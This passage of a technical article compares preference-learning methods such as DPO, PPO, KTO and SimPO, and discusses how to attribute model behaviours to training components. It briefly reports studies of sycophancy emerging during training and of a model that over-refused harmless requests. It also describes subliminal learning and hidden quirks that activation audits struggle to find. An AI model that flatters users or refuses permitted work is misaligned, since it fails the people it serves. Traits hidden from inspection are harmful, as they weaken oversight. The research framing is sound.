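The restraint can also leave the original ranking in place. Suppose every labeller prefers B to A. At β = 1, the IPO loss reaches zero when B is 0.5 · exp(0.5), or 0.82, times as likely as A, so the policy still writes the rejected answer more often. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that zero IPO loss leaves the ranking wrong whenever the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough. IPO also doesn't determine what happens to C. The loss controls the ratio between the two responses,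 but each can still move far from the reference model, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too.

### KTO: ratings in place of pairs

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) drops the assumption that feedback has to come in pairs. It needs only single responses that someone has marked as good or bad, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that a chatbot's users give. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. With ρ for the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the losses are

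- good response: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(ρ − z₀)))
- bad response: λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ)))

The reference point z₀ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. It replaces the second response in a pair, so a good response's log-probability has to rise above its value under the reference model by more than this overall divergence. Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy, so the method estimates it roughly by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to good and bad examples respectively, and developers can adjust them when the data has too many of either.

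KTO also weights difficult examples differently from DPO. DPO gives the greatest weight to pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong, while KTO reduces an example's influence when its log-ratio is far from z₀ in either direction. This protects the policy from learning mistaken labels, but it also means the policy may never learn from hard examples that are labeled correctly.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples, and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, using KTO instead of DPO raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. KTO also outperformed DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples, so its performance did not depend on the examples coming in pairs.

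### SimPO: no reference model

DPO rewards a response for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model. When the finished model writes text, only its own probabilities matter. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) therefore makes that average the implicit reward:

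loss = −average of log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected response's score. Without the division by length, training produced longer and worse responses.

This loss has no reference model, so β only scales the rewards and no longer sets a penalty for drift. Meng and colleagues found that the policy stayed close to its starting point anyway, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. These conditions depend on the training run, so a developer who raises the learning rate loses the protection.

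They also compared the methods on two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on public data | 8.4% | 15.1% | 11.8% | 13.1% | 21.5% |
| Mistral's own chat model | 17.1% | 26.8% | 20.3% | 24.5% | 32.1% |

IPO's better behaviour on toy problems did not carry over to this benchmark, and KTO performed worse than DPO, the reverse of its developers' result. Each team's method performed best in that team's own comparison. The tests and settings probably differ too much for either result to establish a general ranking.

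### Bringing sampling back

Online DPO keeps the preference data on-policy by collecting new pairs during training:

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to a prompt.
2. A labeller picks a better and a worse one.
3. The DPO loss updates the policy on that pair.
4. The updated policy writes the next responses.

Iterated DPO does the same in larger batches. For example, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sampled 16 responses per prompt from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, trained on pairs built from them, and started the next round from the resulting model.

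Fresh samples can expose displacement. If the policy has drifted to writing C 90% of the time, 18% of its sampled pairs will compare C with A or B. Labellers nearly always reject C in these pairs, so the next updates lower C's probability. A fixed dataset of A–B pairs would not provide this correction.

People cannot label responses fast enough to keep up with training, so the labeller is usually a model. In an early version called online AI feedback, a language model chose between two samples. Other versions use a reward model. Meng and colleagues did one round of this in their chat-model experiments. The model wrote five responses per prompt, and the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the preference pair. A stronger reward model gave significantly better results. The DPO loss contains no separate reward model, but the pipeline around it often does, and that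 reward model's errors can reach the policy through the labels.

Online training also requires a choice of reference model. *BPO* (2024) notes that online methods still penalised drift from a fixed reference model even when later versions of the policy had written the samples, and proposes measuring drift from the model that wrote the samples. The same β then restrains the policy less, as with the reference resets in reinforcement learning.

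A DPO model can label its own samples, because its implicit reward scores any response. *SAIL* (2026) applies this idea to image generation and describes it as a way to do without outside annotators. Like the continuously updated reward model that Huang and colleagues tested, self-labelling adds no new human judgements, so it would probably leave a learned preference for B in place.

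## Whether direct methods and reinforcement learning give the same model

DPO and the classic recipe start from the same objective, so they might be expected to produce the same model. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some set of scores.
2. The policy's network can represent the best policy for those scores.
3. The preference pairs cover the responses that matter.
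4. Each procedure reaches the optimum of its own loss.

If all four premises hold, a reward model recovers the scores, up to a constant for each prompt, and PPO finds the best policy for those scores, π*. DPO's loss is lowest at the same π*. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that DPO loses no generality by doing without a separate reward model, because any set of Bradley–Terry scores is, up to those constants, the implicit reward of some policy. Under these premises, developers could choose between the methods on cost alone. In experiments, however, the models usually differ, so some of the premises must fail in practice.

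### Preferences that no set of scores can fit

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) consider the Bradley–Terry assumption unreasonable for labels pooled from many people, whose different views can produce circular preferences when combined. In the lightning example, suppose labellers choose B over A, A over C and C over B, each 73% of the time, and the dataset contains equally many pairs of each kind. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, because each response wins against one rival as often as it loses to the other. With equal scores, PPO and DPO both leave the policy at the reference model.

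Azar and colleagues' proof implies that both methods fail in the same way when this premise is false. This can make both models worse, but it doesn't explain why they differ.

### A policy that cannot represent the optimum

The formula for π* adjusts the probability of every response separately. A language model cannot do this because it has far fewer weights than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses a policy with only one adjustable number, θ, to show what can go wrong.

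The policy chooses among three responses with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are proportional to exp(−θ), exp(θ) and 1, respectively. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Suppose almost every pair in the dataset compares the middling response with the worst. Labellers prefer the middling one 73% of the time, and DPO can match this rate only by raising θ, which makes the middling response more likely and the best one less likely. The table gives the results for β = 10.

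| Training | Best | Middling | Worst | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly middling–worst pairs | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| DPO, mostly best–middling pairs | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true scores | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 1.02 |

Training with DPO on the first dataset makes the policy worse. The labels are accurate and unlimited, and every response starts with a probability of one third, so neither noise nor poor coverage explains this. DPO selects the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels. If no available policy predicts them all, the most common pairs determine which errors remain. A separate reward model can learn all three scores, and reinforcement learning then selects the θ that is best on average.

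A reward model can also be too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) identifies which method does better in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. "RLHF" here has its strict sense.

| | Reward model can represent the true scores | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good |
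| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

If the reward model and the policy are limited in exactly the same way, so that they can express the same rewards, the two methods perform equally well. Swamy and colleagues proved a similar result. Shi and colleagues also found that when only the policy is limited, collecting new pairs with online DPO does not always close the gap.

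They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing reward model as the source of true preferences. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model used in RLHF by training only its scoring head and last layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was weak and the reward was exact, and worse when the reward model was weak.

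When the policy and the reward model are the same size, the policy is more likely to be the limited one because it has the harder task. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy writes one token at a time, so to express the same preference it must encode, at every token, how well the response is likely to turn out from there. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is why developers can often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. They also suggest that DPO matched or beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' original comparison because the reward model used there was relatively weak.

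Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a remedy that gives each training response an extra adjustable number to absorb the part of the score that the policy cannot express. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions in many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. They compared AuxDPO with other direct methods but not with PPO, so the gain doesn't show that AuxDPO reaches the policy that RLHF would find.

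### Missing pairs and incomplete training

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved that every policy PPO can reach from a given dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some policies that minimise this loss. In their counterexample, the preference pairs never include a nonsense answer, C, and a policy can minimise the DPO loss while still writing C 90% of the time. The counterexample relies on the reference model giving C zero probability, since PPO can never make such a response more likely.

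Real language models give every response at least a tiny probability, so in principle PPO can go equally wrong. A reward model that scored A at 1, B at 2 and C at 5.85 would fit the A–B labels perfectly, and at β = 1 the best policy for those scores would also write C 90% of the time. A small experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests the risk is lower in practice. They trained simple networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and left many pairs out of the data. Although the reward model overrated some of the missing responses, the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. But DPO raised the probability of one missing response from 0.11 to 0.23.

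With limited data, the methods can also give different results even when both networks could represent the right answer. Suppose preferences depend on only k of a response's d features. For a constructed task with two-token responses, Shi and colleagues proved that a reward model trained to favor such sparse rules can have an error of order (k log d)/n after n comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, k log d is about 69, compared with 1,000 for d, so DPO would need many times more comparisons. DPO can't benefit from the rule's simplicity in the same way because its policy has to learn a combination of the reward and the reference model's probabilities. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank.

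PPO may fall short of its optimum too. Xu and colleagues noticed that DPO led many academic benchmarks while companies used PPO for their best-known chatbots, and suspected that poor PPO implementations explained the discrepancy. They found that PPO needed normalised advantages, large batches and a reference model that is slowly updated towards the policy. With these changes, it beat DPO in all their experiments, which ranged from dialogue to competitive programming. The moving reference model loosens the KL penalty, so part of PPO's lead over DPO may come from optimising a slightly different objective.

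### Comparisons across model sizes

Comparisons between published results are unreliable because each team uses its own models, data and code. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) kept these the same for eight algorithms and trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts, and SFT used the reference solutions. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved for the main methods. SGRPO is a version of GRPO, and a dash means no result.

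| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

The ranking depends on model size. SimPO had the lowest score of these methods at the three smaller sizes and the highest at 7 billion parameters, where SFT barely improved on the starting model. At 1.5 billion parameters reinforcement learning came first, but at 0.5 billion it was slightly behind SFT and DPO. Li did not run reinforcement learning on the two larger models, so its lead may not hold at those sizes.

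Much of the reversal has to do with answer format. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 10.7% of the problems under strict scoring and 62.9% when the scoring program accepted other formats. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO led SFT by 9.4 points under strict scoring but by only about 0.6 points under flexible scoring. The 7-billion-parameter runs also updated only a small set of added weights, although this made little difference in a check at 3 billion parameters.

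The methods differed much less outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, but only 0.5 points on both a harder mathematics benchmark and general reasoning tests. These results come from one model family and involve no human preferences, so they may not apply to tone, safety or helpfulness.

### The algorithm compared with other choices

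*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an older study that covers more kinds of behaviour. The researchers started from the 13-billion-parameter SFT model of Tülu 2, a predecessor of Tülu 3. They varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the PPO prompts one at a time, and measured the average score on 11 benchmarks. The SFT model scored 56.8.

| Component | Change | Effect on average score (points) |
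|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Best of 14 datasets instead of the worst, both with DPO | +9.5 |
| Algorithm | PPO instead of DPO, averaged over five datasets | +0.7 |
| Reward model size | 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion | +0.6 |
| Reward model data | A mixture of datasets instead of the best one | −0.6 to −1.0 |
| Prompts for PPO | More mathematics and coding prompts | −0.3 to −0.7 |

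The figure for data is the gap between the best and worst datasets, so it is not directly comparable with the others. Training on the worst, a set of votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Training on the best, UltraFeedback (a set of responses rated by a language model), raised the average by 4.2 points over SFT. But even a small change to the labels mattered as much as the algorithm. Averaging UltraFeedback's ratings for separate qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, instead of using its single overall rating added 0.7 points.

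Models trained with PPO and DPO can have similar average scores and still behave differently. PPO's average was 0.7 points higher than DPO's, but it raised coding scores by 2.9 points, safety by 2.3 and reasoning by 1.3, and lowered truthfulness by 2.5. PPO models also reasoned step by step far more often on mathematics problems.

Improving the reward model did little to improve the policy. When Ivison and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 16 samples, the larger model's picks beat the SFT model by 10.3 points and the smaller model's by 5.8. But the policies trained against them with PPO were only 0.6 points apart, and most of that difference came from mathematics. The choice of training prompts helped when they closely matched the test. With the larger reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, PPO raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 62%.

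### Separating the reward, the data and the loss

Replacing DPO with PPO changes the reward (from implicit to explicit), the data (from fixed pairs to fresh samples) and the loss. If the PPO model is better, any one of these changes could be the reason, or one could help while another harms. The 0.7-point difference reported by Ivison and colleagues and the results of Xu and colleagues are therefore evidence about the combined effect of all three changes.

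Li's ranking of the components has the same problem. Li attributes about 9 points to online training and about 1 point to the loss, but the 9 points are the gap between SGRPO and DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. SGRPO differs from DPO in its loss and its explicit reward as well as its use of fresh samples, and Li ran it without a KL penalty.

Li's evidence on the loss is cleaner. Li trained DPO and 19 variants five times each at 1.5 billion parameters. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. The test could have missed moderate gains, since the best variant scored 4.1 points above DPO but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The loss can also matter a lot within reinforcement learning. At the same model size, a version of GRPO that applies its loss to whole responses instead of tokens solved 39.6% of the problems, compared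 with 58.0% for SGRPO, although the GRPO version's score came from an earlier checkpoint. "About 1 point" is therefore too low as a general estimate.

Swamy and colleagues removed the loss from the comparison by using DPO for both offline and online training. They worked with Pythia models, a family of open models, on summaries of Reddit posts:

1. They trained one policy with ordinary DPO on human preference pairs.
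2. They trained a separate reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint.
3. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became a new pair.
4. They trained on these pairs with the same loss, settings and number of steps as in ordinary DPO.

GPT-4o judged the results, and online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. The gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the preference data. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. Both methods use the same loss, so these gains must come from the explicit reward model, the fresh samples, or both.

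The explicit reward model helps when the samples stay the same. Swamy and colleagues used several reward models to select the best of n summaries from one policy. The ordinary reward model gave the best results, a reward model that had to compute its score from token probabilities did worse, and DPO's implicit reward, which also involves the reference model, did worst. Their accuracy on held-out human preferences followed the same order. DPO's implicit reward could still identify better-than-average summaries among the DPO policy's own samples, so fresh samples have some value even without an explicit reward model.

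Another of their experiments suggests that the source of the samples also matters. They replaced the human preference data with pairs written by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o, so offline DPO trained on samples from its own starting policy. Online DPO from the same starting point then did no better than offline DPO. The change of labeller may have contributed, but the result fits the view that part of the original gap came from training on other models' responses. A further round using samples from the improved policy still raised the win rate.

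Google DeepMind's *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) also concludes that fresh samples play a central role. In its experiments, neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data could explain the gap on its own. Offline training produced policies that were better at telling which of two responses was preferred but worse at writing good responses.

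Swamy and colleagues doubt that fresh samples help by themselves, because the reward model's labels add no new information about what people want. They propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are best for simple rules, while DPO has to search among all policies.

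Under this hypothesis, the gap should vanish when judging is no easier than writing, and two experiments supported this. In one, summaries were only two words long, and online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point. The other scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference, and online training brought no improvement. Judging was no easier than writing in that case because a judge would need to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could write it out. The hypothesis also fits the finding that reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as larger ones.

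The information argument applies to an ideal learner, and real training may still need the samples to transfer what the reward model has learned to the policy. The evidence therefore suggests that most of the gap comes from applying a good explicit reward model to the policy's own samples, and a smaller part from the choice among DPO-style losses. The reward model does have to be good. When Shi and colleagues trained both RLHF and online DPO on fresh samples, RLHF with a weak reward model did worse than online DPO.

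## What it takes to attribute a behaviour to a component

Comparisons of DPO with PPO are hard to interpret because several things change at once, and other claims about post-training have the same problem. Claiming that a component caused a behaviour means comparing the finished model with one trained the same way except for that component, and that second model usually doesn't exist.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define the influence of a single training example as such a comparison, and the definition also works for whole components:

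effect = average of (behaviour of the model trained with the change − behaviour of the original model)

The behaviour has to be measured as a number, such as the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, and averaged over several training runs, because two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models. The investigator also has to specify exactly what the change is and what training follows it. For example, "without DPO" could mean stopping after SFT or giving the model more SFT on the preferred responses, and these two comparisons can give different results.

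People who ask which component caused a behaviour may want to know any of four things:

- at which stage the behaviour appeared
- which component it needs, so that removing the component removes the behaviour
- which component is enough to produce it
- where it first arose

In the lightning example, the reference model gives the popular false answer, B, 30% of the time, and the best policy at β = 1 gives it 57% of the time. The increase appears during policy optimisation, but most of it depends on the reward model's bias towards B. With an unbiased score, the figure would be 33%. The bias arose earlier, among labellers who believed the myth. A developer who knows only that the increase appears during policy optimisation might rerun PPO with different settings when new labels would do more good.

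### Why percentage shares depend on the order

Suppose a developer first trains a policy with β = 1 and an unbiased score, which gives answers A and B a 1 each. A later version uses the biased score, which gives B a 2, and lowers β to 0.5, which strengthens the optimisation. The table shows the share of answer B under each combination of score and β.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased score | 0.328 | 0.333 |
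| Biased score | 0.571 | 0.786 |

The share of B rises by 0.458 from the first version to the later one. If the developer strengthens the optimisation first, that step adds 0.004 (before rounding) and the biased score then adds 0.454. If the developer introduces the biased score first, it adds 0.242 and the stronger optimisation then adds 0.216. Stronger optimisation therefore accounts for 1% or 47% of the rise, depending on the order, and both calculations are correct.

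The formula for the best policy explains why:

log(π*(B)/π*(A)) = log(π_ref(B)/π_ref(A)) + (r(B) − r(A))/β

Halving β doubles the effect of any gap between the two scores. With an unbiased score the gap is zero, so stronger optimisation doesn't change the balance between A and B, and the extra 0.004 comes only from the decline of the nonsense answer, C. Measuring the behaviour on the formula's logarithmic scale doesn't settle how much stronger optimisation contributes. The total rise on that scale is 2, of which stronger optimisation contributes 0 if the score is unbiased and 1 if it is biased.

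Averaging over both orders gives a single figure, 24%. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, and it splits the part that needs both causes equally between them. Nothing in the training process requires that split. The four numbers in the table are still well defined, and so is the effect of one change when the other setting is stated. It is therefore sound to say that halving β raised the share of B by 0.216 with the biased score, but not that optimisation caused 47% of the problem.

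### What each method can show

The main methods answer different questions, and most of them do not require training all four versions.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints before and after a stage | When the behaviour appeared | Whether the stage would affect another starting model in the same way |
| Retraining with one component changed | Whether the behaviour needs that component in that recipe | Its effect in other recipes |
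| Deleting training examples | Whether the behaviour needs those examples | Whether the remaining examples teach the same thing |
| Replacing the responses in examples | Whether different responses would change the behaviour | How much the original responses contributed |
| Estimating single examples' influence | Which examples are worth testing | The effect of large changes and of groups of examples |
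| Comparing internal activations | What changed inside the network | Which data or rewards changed it |

Comparing checkpoints takes little work when the developer has released them, but the result may not carry over to other models. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that a measure of deference in OLMo-3 7B rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when instruction data was added late in pretraining. In another open model, Apertus 8B, the measure stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during SFT.

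A single sequence of checkpoints also can't separate the effect of a stage from the effect of the model it started from. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore varies both the starting model and the stage. Three SFT models, one Republican-leaning, one neutral and one Democratic-leaning, each went through a second stage of SFT, DPO or GRPO on eleven mixtures of political data. Longer sequences brought the total to 297 checkpoints. Some models with the same SFT and DPO history had the same political leaning after GRPO on very different mixtures, so the last stage's data were a poor guide to the final model's leaning.

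The most direct test is to retrain with one component changed, as Movva and colleagues did when they changed only the labels behind a reward model. But retraining is expensive, and a change that has little effect in one recipe may have a large effect in another, as with β in the lightning example.

Deleting training examples and rewriting them can have very different effects on a model's behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For each of four models, they estimated which SFT examples most encouraged or discouraged this behaviour, selected 2.5% of the data, and retrained the model from the same starting point with the examples in the same order. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses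 with ones that declined to answer made the models decline more often, and replacing them with direct answers made the models decline less often. Rewriting the selected examples also had a larger effect than rewriting random ones.

A large effect from rewriting examples shows that new responses to the same prompts are enough to change the behaviour, but not that the original examples caused it. Deleting the originals tests whether they are necessary for the behaviour, and the effect should be small if many other examples train the same behaviour.

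Luo and colleagues chose their examples with influence functions, which estimate an example's effect without retraining:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here f is the behaviour and L(z) is the training loss on example z. The vector −∇L(z) is the direction in which training on z moves the weights, and H⁻¹ adjusts this for the curvature of the loss over the whole dataset. ∇f measures how the behaviour changes with the weights. The formula is exact only for a tiny change in how much z counts towards the total loss.

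Different influence methods often rank the same examples differently, which researchers usually attribute to approximation error. Li and colleagues tested this on an image classifier simple enough to calculate each example's effect exactly. Even the exact rankings differed depending on whether they removed an example or gave it more weight. The ranking after a single training step barely correlated with the one from the influence-function formula. At least part of the disagreement therefore comes from the methods measuring different things.

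Removing one example at a time also gives results that are highly sensitive to randomness in retraining and tend to miss the effects of groups, according to *Under the Influence* (2026). If a hundred similar examples teach a model to open with a compliment, removing any one of them may change nothing. In PPO and other on-policy methods, the policy generates its own later training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing an example can change which examples come afterwards, so the investigator must decide whether to keep the later data fixed or let the model generate it again.

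Comparing activations, the numbers computed inside a network, can reveal traces of training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran unrelated web text through models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Adding the difference back while the model wrote produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data. A language model with access to these results identified the broad subject more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces.

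Ordinary post-training uses very mixed data, so the traces may be much fainter there. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the models showed a given quirk about equally often. How easily activation tools could find the quirk still depended strongly on the training method. Quirks built into the original DPO stage were often harder to find than those added afterwards, and quirks a student model had picked up from a teacher's responses were generally much harder to find. Failure to find a trace is therefore weak evidence that a component had no effect.

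Swapping internal parts between checkpoints gives stronger evidence than comparing the checkpoints. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measures how easily a hint in the prompt sways a model's answer, and found that this susceptibility rose between the DPO checkpoint and the final reinforcement learning checkpoint in 12 of 13 tests. Swapping the attention (the part of the network that moves information between positions in the text) in six middle layers transferred most of the difference from one checkpoint to the other. The researchers also swapped random layers as a control. The swap locates the change in the network, but finding which prompts or rewards produced it would still require retraining.

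### Hidden recipes, inherited data and simultaneous changes

Outsiders often don't know which components a developer used. For example, text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF, but some people blamed RLHF for its narrow range of outputs, and testing the finished model alone could not have revealed the mistake. Developers have the necessary checkpoints and data, so they have produced the most informative accounts of commercial models, such as Google's tests with swapped teacher responses in Gemini and OpenAI's explanation of why its models mentioned goblins so often.

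Training data written by earlier models can hide a behaviour's origin even when the recipe is public. One of the models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* had learned a preference for cats from number sequences written by a teacher model with that preference. The examples contained only numbers, so reading them would not have revealed the preference. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) measures it by the probability that a student assigns to the teacher's favourite animal as the next word of unfinished first-person sentences about preferences. Szablewski and colleagues avoided the effect by using teachers and students built on different base models, but commercial developers have good reasons to use teachers from the same family as the student, because they are convenient.

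SFT data generated by a teacher model can also pass on the effects of the teacher's preference training, as with Muse Glimmer, so an investigator who traces a behaviour to SFT may not have found its origin. Comparing two companies' models built on the same base model may also fail to identify the source, because the models probably differ in SFT data, preference data and optimiser all at once.

### Differences that only later training reveals

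Retraining experiments usually start from checkpoints with similar benchmark scores, on the assumption that they will also respond similarly to the next stage of training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tested this assumption by looking for a "pretraining imprint", a difference that no benchmark shows after SFT but that affects how a model responds to further training.

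One experiment started with six copies of a version of OLMo-2-1B that had been trained on 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on another 500 million. One copy got ordinary web text. Another got safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. The other four got differently filtered web text, discussions of values and AI behaviour, mathematics, and synthetic educational material, respectively. All six then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on UltraFeedback.

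After SFT, the web and safety copies differed by only about one point on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The reinforcement learning stage then taught the models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. The table shows how much each copy's refusal rate for harmful requests fell after SFT.

| Training after SFT | Web copy | Safety copy |
|---|---|---|
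| DPO on UltraFeedback | −32.2 points | −24.0 points |
| GRPO on arithmetic | −16.9 points | −6.1 points |

Both copies reached about 59% accuracy on the arithmetic, so the safety copy did not keep its refusals by learning less. Comparing the model before and after DPO would correctly show that refusals fell, but not that the size of the fall depended on text used to train the model before SFT. Here too, there is no single answer to how much of the fall is "due to DPO".

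The order of the text mattered. When Lu and colleagues gave two copies the same safety and web text in opposite orders, the copy given the safety text last lost 34.8 points on one refusal test, while the copy given it first lost 50.7. The amount of refusal language alone did not explain the protection, because the discussions of AI behaviour contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent benefit.

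The effect shrinks when the final window is a smaller part of pretraining. On a raw average of three refusal tests, the safety text preserved 9.1 points when it amounted to about 1% of earlier training, but only about half a point in a model that had already read 4 trillion tokens. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than become better at recognising harm. The main experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model. A second model family gave a similar result, although its copies were less well matched after SFT.

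Other abilities show the same kind of hidden difference. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best from the other 55%. *No Second Run* (2026) similarly reports that base-model scores do not fully predict how much checkpoints will gain from post-training. Matching two models on a benchmark therefore does not make them interchangeable in an experiment.

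### Random rewards as a placebo

Medical trials give some patients a placebo because people may improve for reasons unrelated to the drug. The equivalent for reinforcement learning is a reward that contains no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard benchmark.

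| What earned a reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among the model's earlier samples | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Making the reward informative added only 7.7 of the 29.1 points. Without the random condition, it would have been natural to credit the whole gain to feedback on correctness. The 7.7-point figure applies to this model and benchmark. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and for OLMo2-7B only rewarding correct answers produced a significant gain.

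Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen result to a behaviour the model already had. It wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code, and those solutions were more often correct than the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training, but the same sentence made the Llama and OLMo models worse.

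It is less clear why random rewards should strengthen a habit, since they are as likely to punish it as to reward it. Shao and colleagues pointed to GRPO's clipping. With a limit of 20% per update, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002, so clipping may favour what the model already does. When they removed clipping, they saw no reliable improvement, although some runs improved by chance. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to this clipping bias.

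Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued instead that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It completed none of the problems in a benchmark released after the model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this view with an analysis of the network, reporting that spurious rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers.

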